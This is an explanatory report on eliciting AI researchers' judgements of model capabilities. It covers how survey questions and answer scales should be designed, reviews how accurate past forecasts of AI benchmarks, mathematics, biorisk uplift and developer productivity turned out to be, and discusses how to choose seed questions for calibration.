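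METR checked whether each person's answers were consistent. It gave each response points for problems such as impossible divisions of working time or value estimates that pointed in opposite directions, and removed ten of 359 responses. Only about a third of respondents had no problems. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, but answers to the fraction question did not match those to the months question as they should have. The number of copies was also not clearly higher than the number of months, although METR had expected coordination overhead to raise it.

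Such checks can catch careless answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group it examined. Many of them knew of METR's earlier trial, in which developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but it might instead have made them overcorrect, or AI might help less with their kind of work. Without an independent measure of each person's output, we can't assume that low answers are more accurate than high ones.

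The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. The medians are therefore weak evidence about technical workers in general. The gap between speed and value is more informative because the same people answered both questions.

METR advises AI companies to define the quantity carefully, ask about value, and prioritize asking managers or productivity researchers over the people whose output is being estimated. Managers may be better placed to judge whether extra output mattered to a project. Greenblatt would ask employees who understand the different definitions and are interested in forecasting, even if they do not represent the whole company. Neither proposal comes with evidence that the chosen group is more accurate. A company could ask both groups and keep their answers separate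 until it can check them.

### Choosing answer options for a decision

Once the quantity is clear, the organisers have to choose a scale for the answers. The right scale depends on what the company will do with the result.

Suppose that missing a dangerous capability costs 20 times as much as taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability. Skipping the precaution has an expected cost of 20*p*. Taking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, if a precaution that proves necessary counts as costing nothing. The precaution is the cheaper choice when

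20*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21, which is about 4.8%.

A researcher who thinks the chance is 1% and one who thinks it is 45% should then recommend opposite actions. On the Opus 4.6 survey, both would have ticked the same box, "under 50%", which is why METR objected to it. A boundary at 50% would suit a decision in which both mistakes are equally bad. If the worse mistake is *r* times as bad as the other, the boundary should be at 1/(*r* + 1), so a ratio of 99 to 1 would put it at 1%.

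Coarse options also hide how opinion is distributed. If 12 of 16 researchers think the chance is 1% and four think it is 30%, all 16 tick "under 50%" and the result looks unanimous. The mean of their probabilities, 8.25%, is high enough to require the precaution, but the median, 1%, is not. The company can't use the survey until it knows about this split and has chosen how to combine the answers.

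Fixed options are quick to answer and spare people from inventing a precise number. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* let staff choose answers including "0-20% more done in the same time", 20–40% more and 40–60% more. Such bands are adequate for a rough picture of how helpful a tool is. They would be much less useful for the probability of a dangerous capability, because the lowest band would cover both sides of the 4.8% boundary. Band edges also need care, because a person with a 20% gain fits two of the survey's bands, and someone with a 3% gain could choose either the lowest band or "No significant change".

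Letting people write any percentage avoids having to choose where answer ranges begin and end. Answers are still imprecise because people round, mostly to multiples of five and ten, although many give finer answers near 0% and 100%. If the boundary for triggering a precaution lies between 3% and 5%, a researcher who believes 3% but writes "5%" crosses it by rounding. The organisers can show the boundary beside the answer box and ask anyone close to it which side they mean, but this also tells respondents which answers will trigger the precaution.

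For a quantity such as productivity, quantiles are more useful than a single probability or best guess, which leaves out too much. Suppose two researchers both give 2x as their median estimate of serial acceleration, but one puts the 95% quantile at 3x and the other at 8x. If the logarithm of each estimate follows a bell curve, the first researcher gives almost no chance to an acceleration above 5.3x, the level at which progress doubles under Greenblatt's formula. The second gives it about 12%. With the 20-to-1 costs above, only the second researcher's answer justifies a precaution, but a survey of best guesses would record the two answers as identical.

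Giving quantiles takes more effort and some training, and people may skip such questions or answer them incoherently. Respondents to METR's survey already complained that it was tiring. It makes sense to ask for quantiles only for the few quantities that a decision depends on.

### When a forecast of opinion looks like a probability

Even on a clear answer scale, a number can mislead if readers mistake what it refers to. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast what share of panellists would call progress slow, moderate or rapid in 2030, and their average forecast for "rapid" was 23%. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reported this forecast vote share as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

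In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected to the question partly because a forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" would give the same answer, 30%, as one who is 99% sure. Bouchard compared this with asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% would answer 100%, and someone who puts it at 49% would answer 0%.

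Those answers are the best ones if the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the true share. If the penalty is the squared distance, the best answer is the average share the forecaster expects. When volcanologists never make mistakes, that average equals the forecaster's probability of an eruption, so someone who puts the eruption at 51% would also forecast a 51% share.

Panellists can misjudge the pace of AI progress, so a panellist's forecast of the share who will choose "rapid" may not match the probability they give to rapid progress. For example, a panellist might give rapid progress a 20% chance, expect 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expect 10% to choose "rapid" even if it does not. The expected share is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the panellist's best answer is 26% under squared-error scoring, but 10% under absolute-error scoring. Someone who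 thinks rapid progress is impossible but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway would also answer 26%.

In its corrected report, the institute states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". One of the report's authors defended the design because it lets the institute reward accuracy. In 2030 the institute will be able to score the forecasts against a count of votes, even if people are still arguing about whether progress was rapid. That is an advantage, but the forecasts don't show what each expert believes about AI itself. A laboratory that wants to reward accuracy and also learn experts' own views should ask respondents both what they think and what they expect their colleagues to say.

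Bouchard also disliked the three scenarios. In the slowest one, AI can already handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents could not choose "none of these", and seeing this scenario at the bottom of the scale might pull their answers upwards. The report's author replied that respondents were choosing the best match, which covers even slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Disagreement about what AI can do now therefore affected how people used the answer scale, and one question could not separate it from disagreement about the future.

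The format of the number also matters, especially for small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, described by Bouchard, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage. The median was one in 15 million when respondents were asked for odds of one in some number and given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second, which suggests that many respondents had no settled belief about the probability. A company whose decision depends on whether a probability is above or below 4.8% should first try more than one format on a few people and, if the answers differ, find out why.

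### Conditional questions

Researchers can agree about what a piece of evidence would mean but disagree about whether it will appear. Conditional questions separate these two judgments. The organisers describe a possible result and ask respondents what they would believe if it occurred.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot of this method with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten superforecasters and eight people METR calls experts, who had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. METR measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both more computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count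 as having tripled in speed if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, and the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Most of their disagreement about the acceleration seems to concern whether AI will reach that level. A test of month-long projects would be worth building because its result would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

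High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have done little to change either group's views, because many of their members already expected AI to do that well by 2027. A laboratory can find out whether people already expect a result before it spends money on a test.

The groups still disagreed under other conditions. Experts thought that a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four events in the survey and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, and a gap remained even when they supposed that the acceleration had happened. Their written explanations show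 part of the reason. Although both groups had read the same definition of the acceleration, experts generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, while superforecasters were split on this.

The pilot had 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by factors of thousands, so it is better evidence for the method than for any particular number. It also shows why organisers should ask for more than one conditional probability. The experts' median barely changed when they assumed that AI would succeed at month-long projects. They may have expected that success anyway, or thought it would matter little. Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by also asking how likely success is and what the experts would believe if it did not happen.

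The organisers can also use those extra answers to check each person's reasoning. An overall probability has to be an average of the probabilities with and without the condition, weighted by how likely each case is. Someone who gives 8% overall and 18% if the projects succeed cannot consistently think success is more than about 44% likely, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. If the same person says that success is 60% likely, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and the organisers can ask about it without knowing any of the true answers.

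The same approach would help with the survey question about an entry-level researcher's job, which called for several judgements at once. The organisers could instead describe ten week-long projects that junior researchers had completed, and ask how many the model would finish with no more help than a new employee gets. They would then ask each respondent how likely it is that the model could do the job if it finished eight. Respondents who disagree only about how many it would finish can settle that by running the model on the projects. If one would still say 10% after eight successes and another 70%, they disagree about what the job requires, and they should resolve that before running the test.

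## How wrong past judgements of AI capability were, and in which direction

Forecasters have been answering precise questions about AI for years, and enough of those questions now have results to score the forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI to do worse on tests than it did. But in two trials of how much AI helped people with practical work, they expected more benefit than the researchers measured. A capability surprise is a measured AI result, higher or lower than expected, that most forecasters had thought unlikely.

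### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

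Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four results:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
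| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The same advance in language models lay behind all four misses, though, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to miss every question. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all of them would happen. If the results could only have happened together, the chance would have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities.

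Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than actually was, and the experts expected almost twice as much as the superforecasters.

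The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both hydrogen and AI. They were therefore more accurate about hydrogen, which fell short of expectations, and less accurate about AI, which advanced quickly. Their errors on AI do not show that they have worse judgement in general, but their accuracy on hydrogen is also no reason to prefer their forecasts about AI.

Participants did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

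Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. A company that asks its researchers to predict a test score should therefore compare their answers with a trend line. This is harder for a target question such as whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, because there are no past measurements to extend.

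The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy about the near future correlated with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so selecting the most accurate participants would have changed the group's long-run estimates very little. Short-run accuracy may still predict long-run accuracy, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100.

An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. The tournament offered money for accuracy.

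### The expert panel since 2025

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, had already seen several years of surprising progress, but their forecasts of test scores were still too low.

In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The score is imprecise because there were only 15 problems, of which the model solved five. A reader of the report pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, although no single model had solved more than one.

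*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast.

He also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. He forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and most panellists expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

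METR's time horizon measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that the median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028 and the median expert in 2030, so this time the superforecasters expected faster progress.

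Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates how often people underestimate progress. A record score can only stay the same or rise, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low in May, but not too high until the year is over. Todd's October review includes several forecasts whose deadlines had not yet passed. The share of forecasts that are too low will probably fall as more deadlines arrive, though early scoring does not account for the forecasts for 2030 that AI passed within weeks.

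Todd blames his own low forecasts on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought of progress on tests as adding percentage points, when it was multiplying scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same trend could take it from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but he would have expected something closer to 12%.

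Forecasters also underestimated some measures of AI use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. However, they correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

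In Todd's assessment, the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months typically took six to 18 months. His assessment is informal, but it is a reason not to assume that people inside AI companies make the same errors as people outside them.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Forecasters were further off on mathematical discovery than on test scores. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million prize. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

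In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists both problems among the long-standing ones that AI has helped to resolve.

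The expert panel came closer, although its question was easier because substantial help from AI also counted. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040. Opinions varied widely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives lower and upper quartiles of 30% and 81%.

A researcher who gave a median date of 2054 may still have thought an earlier solution possible. If they thought a solution was equally likely in every remaining year, that median would imply a chance of about 4% by September 2026. On the same assumption, the panel's 60% by 2040 would imply about 7%. The true figures were probably lower, because most people would expect AI to get better at mathematics over the period.

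Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having original insights. In mathematics, AI began having original insights within a year or so of doing well on problems with known answers. Todd's assumption had seemed sensible, and many people who doubt that a model can do research make a similar one about planning and judgement.

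*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are unusually optimistic about their field. Even if that happened here, the median respondent still expected progress to be much slower than it was.

### Forecasters who already expected rapid progress

Not every group underestimated AI's test scores. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Almost three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

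| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
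| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. Epoch AI scored the forecasts at the end of the year, when forecasts that were too high were as likely to be noticed as ones that were too low, so the results are good evidence against the idea that everyone underestimates test scores.

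Their success depended partly on new information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who answered before the announcement, and that those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. An organiser who compares respondents without recording when they answered could mistake the advantage of answering later for better judgement.

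Some errors were about what companies would do. On Cybench, several respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny. Such a respondent could judge a model's ability correctly and still forecast too low a score.

The respondents were less accurate about dangerous capabilities in biology. They gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with basic training. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would increase and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did.

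People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-run forecasts as those who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-run view to trust.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described much faster progress, with AI fully automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 in reality. In July they revised the figure to about 75%.

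The measures behind the average differed widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Progress fell furthest behind the forecast on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up that already existed when the scenario began.

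The forecasters graded their own work, and the choice of method also affects the grade. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this was a worse measure. In August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. By then, it had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 test scores, including the missed SWE-bench forecast.

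A pace below 100% does not necessarily show bias. Todd points out that the scenario described what its writers thought was the most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecast. If AI progress could be much slower than the most likely course but only slightly faster, then it should usually be slower than such a scenario, even when the forecasters are well calibrated.

### Virology tests and laboratory work

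Forecasts in biology cover both a test score and a practical effect. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. Among other things, the participants predicted when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory experiments.

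Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also achieved another of the listed capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

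The mistake affected which of the experts' risk estimates applied. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so, so the relevant estimate was 1.5%. A company that relied on the headline estimate of 0.3% would have used one-fifth of the risk implied by the experts' own reasoning.

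*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners in a laboratory, which a high score on the test does not show. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

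Before the results were known, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted that share for each group. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their forecasts with what happened:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
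| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Although the virologists knew the most about the work, they overestimated the novices the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The superforecasters again gave lower estimates than the experts, and this time theirs were the most accurate. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about the groups from one result and such small samples.

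Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high for the people with language models. Only four of those 77 people completed the core tasks, a result statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%.

It is less clear that forecasters overestimated how much the models helped. The median forecasts across all forecasters imply that access to models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, while the virologists' medians imply about 1.3. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated a factor of 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out a doubling. The virologists' forecasts implied the benefit closest to this estimate, even though their forecasts of the success rates themselves were the furthest off.

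People with language models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A forecaster who expected some benefit could therefore have been right, even though the final success rates showed none. The finding applies to models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to the models came to think the models had helped them less than they first believed, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. This is another reason for organisers to record how much each respondent has used a model.

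### Experienced software developers

The clearest example of people overestimating AI's help is METR's trial of software developers, run from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes how METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

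The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and paid them for accuracy. The economists expected a reduction of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

After the study, the developers estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time, close to what they had predicted before doing the work. This is especially relevant to staff surveys at AI companies because the developers were describing their own recent experience rather than making a prediction.

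They were much better at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. Someone can therefore be good at telling long tasks from short ones and still be wrong about whether AI speeds up the work. A company that tested its researchers only on how well they ranked tasks by length would miss this error.

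Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to all software work. The projects were large and mature, and the developers knew them well, so AI had less to add. Less experienced people, or people starting new projects, might have saved time with the same tools.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that working time fell by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals, which both include zero, ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the original developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

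The true time savings were probably larger than the study measured. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the study easier to turn down. People who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

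The original forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it may have been about right for the same developers by the end of the year. An organiser who found in 2025 that people overestimated AI's help and kept applying the same correction could have turned a good estimate for later tools into a bad one.

### Errors that everyone shares

A shared error is a mistake in the same direction by most of a group, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose that each person's error is a common bias *b* plus a personal error that is independent of other people's, has an average of zero and has variance *σ*². The expected squared error of the average of *n* people's answers is then

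*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Adding forecasters reduces the error from their individual differences but not the error they share. This fits the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's across all the questions, but both groups of forecasters still gave low probabilities to the AI results.

Unequal weights have the same limit, because a weighted average with no negative weights lies between the lowest and highest answers. In the developer trial, all three groups forecast time savings on average, so no weighted average of those forecasts could have shown even a small slowdown. In the laboratory trial, weighting the superforecasters' median most heavily would have improved the estimate but could not have brought it below 16%. Reaching the right answer would have required correcting for the shared error.

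The direction of that correction depends on the question, because forecasts have most often been too low for test scores and mathematical results, and too high for how much AI helps a person complete practical work. One plausible reason is that a test presents a clear problem with a checkable answer, while practical work also depends on people asking for the right help, spotting mistakes and doing the parts that AI cannot. Forecasters may underestimate both how fast AI improves on tests and how much of practical work the tests don't cover.

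The evidence that people underestimate AI test scores is stronger than the evidence that they overestimate AI's practical help. Several groups underestimated test scores over four years, although the AI Digest respondents mostly did not. The evidence on practical help comes mainly from two trials with models from 2025, and one of them leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. Forecasters also underestimated company revenue, which is a real-world measure, but revenue measures what customers pay for AI and not how much time or skill they gain from it.

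An AI company needs its researchers to answer both kinds of question. When they estimate how much faster a model makes them, they are making the same sort of judgement as METR's developers, so the company has reason to suspect that their estimates are too high. When they say that a model is years away from a difficult intellectual achievement, the record on mathematics suggests that they may be too pessimistic. Whether a model can replace a junior researcher falls between the two, because the model would have to work alone but on long and poorly defined tasks. None of these studies scored such judgements, so they do not show which way to adjust the researchers' answers.

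## Choosing seed questions from past capability surprises

Seed questions can show a company which of its own researchers judge models well, which it cannot learn from how whole groups misjudged AI. Past capability surprises seem a natural source of these questions because most people got them wrong. But researchers already know the famous surprises, and if every question were about a surprise, people who always expect something dramatic would score best.

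### What makes a good seed question

A good seed question resembles the target question and has an answer that anyone can check. Respondents should not know the answer, but skilled ones should be able to estimate it better than unskilled ones.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seeds by how close their subject is to the target's and by whether the answer exists yet. If the target question is whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, their ranking might look like this:

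| | Nobody knows the answer yet | The answer exists, but respondents do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the target | How much of next month's junior research work the model will finish (most desirable) | How much it finished in an unpublished trial (reasonably desirable) |
| Neighbouring subject | The next model's score on a coding test (reasonably desirable) | An older model's unpublished score on a coding test (last resort) |

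Organisers sometimes have to draw seed questions from a neighbouring subject. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, the target question was how a parasite affects a species of oyster, but the combination was new, so there were no data. The organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. A company with a new model could likewise ask how an older model did at the same job, or how the new model did at a different one.

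Hanea and Nane recommend asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the target question, so if the target asks for quantiles, the seeds should too. Quantiles work poorly for small counts. Suppose a researcher's median estimate is that a model will finish one of ten projects. The only lower count is zero, but giving zero as the 5% quantile implies a 5% chance that the model will finish fewer than zero projects. Asking for the percentage of steps the model will complete across all ten projects reduces this problem.

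The wording also has to specify how to determine the answer, including which model version counts, what tools it has and who measures the result. For example, the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 was 33% by one account and 53% by another, so a forecast of 43% was either too high or too low depending on which was used.

Facts that people either know or don't know make poor seeds. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the population of Venice as an example. Experts do no better than other people on such questions, and their answers do not predict how accurate they will be in their own field. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, add that a seed should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that an expert could not reasonably form a judgement. Organisers cannot learn who is better from a question that everyone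 answers well, or from one that depends on luck, such as which of two almost identical models will score higher.

### How many to ask, and how to test them

The usual advice for quantile questions is to use about ten or more seeds. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used between seven and 17 seeds, most often ten. Hanea and Nane think organisers should use at least 15 if they have a full day and no more than 35 target questions, but they say this advice comes from experience rather than proper studies.

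Ten seed questions can identify only large differences between people, according to Cooke's *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022). A well-calibrated person's 90% ranges should miss about one answer in ten. Colson and Cooke calculate that, through bad luck, such a person would still miss three or more of ten about 7% of the time, but five or more only about 0.2% of the time. Missing five therefore casts serious doubt on someone's calibration, but missing two or three does not. Cooke considers ten questions an acceptable compromise because the differences between experts are usually large.

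Seed sets made up of yes-or-no questions need to be larger. Suppose a perfectly calibrated researcher gives a 20% chance to each of ten unrelated events. About 11% of the time none of them happens, and the researcher's Brier score is an excellent 0.04. About 12% of the time four or more happen, and the score is at least 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% to everything. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* describes a study in which 1,147 people answered 36 questions both as probabilities and as quantiles. Quantile answers measured people's skill reliably with fewer questions, although people made more errors and seemed to find the format harder to understand.

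Before using the seeds, organisers should try them on people who know the subject. Hemming and colleagues recommend at least two reviewers. Hanea and Nane suggest a full rehearsal with one or two experts, who can point out ambiguous wording and help estimate how long the questions take. Those experts cannot then be respondents, because they have seen the seeds. This is a problem for a small research team, where the best reviewers may also be the respondents the company most wants.

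Organisers can ask the seed questions first and give feedback on the answers, or mix them in with the target questions. Feedback may help respondents widen ranges that are too narrow, but their seed scores would then measure their judgement before the feedback, while they would answer the target questions after it. Mixing the questions avoids this mismatch and stops tiredness from affecting only the target questions.

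### Results that researchers already know

By December 2026, many AI researchers know that AI scored about 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Asking them to estimate that score would mostly test their memory. Even someone who never saw the number knows that AI has since become very good at mathematics, so they will give a higher answer than they would have in 2024.

Memory is a poor guide to forecasting skill. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects correlations between people's forecasting accuracy and other measures of them. Scores on political knowledge tests correlated with accuracy at only 0.10 to 0.20, while people's Brier scores on one set of forecasts correlated with their Brier scores on another set at 0.36 to 0.75.

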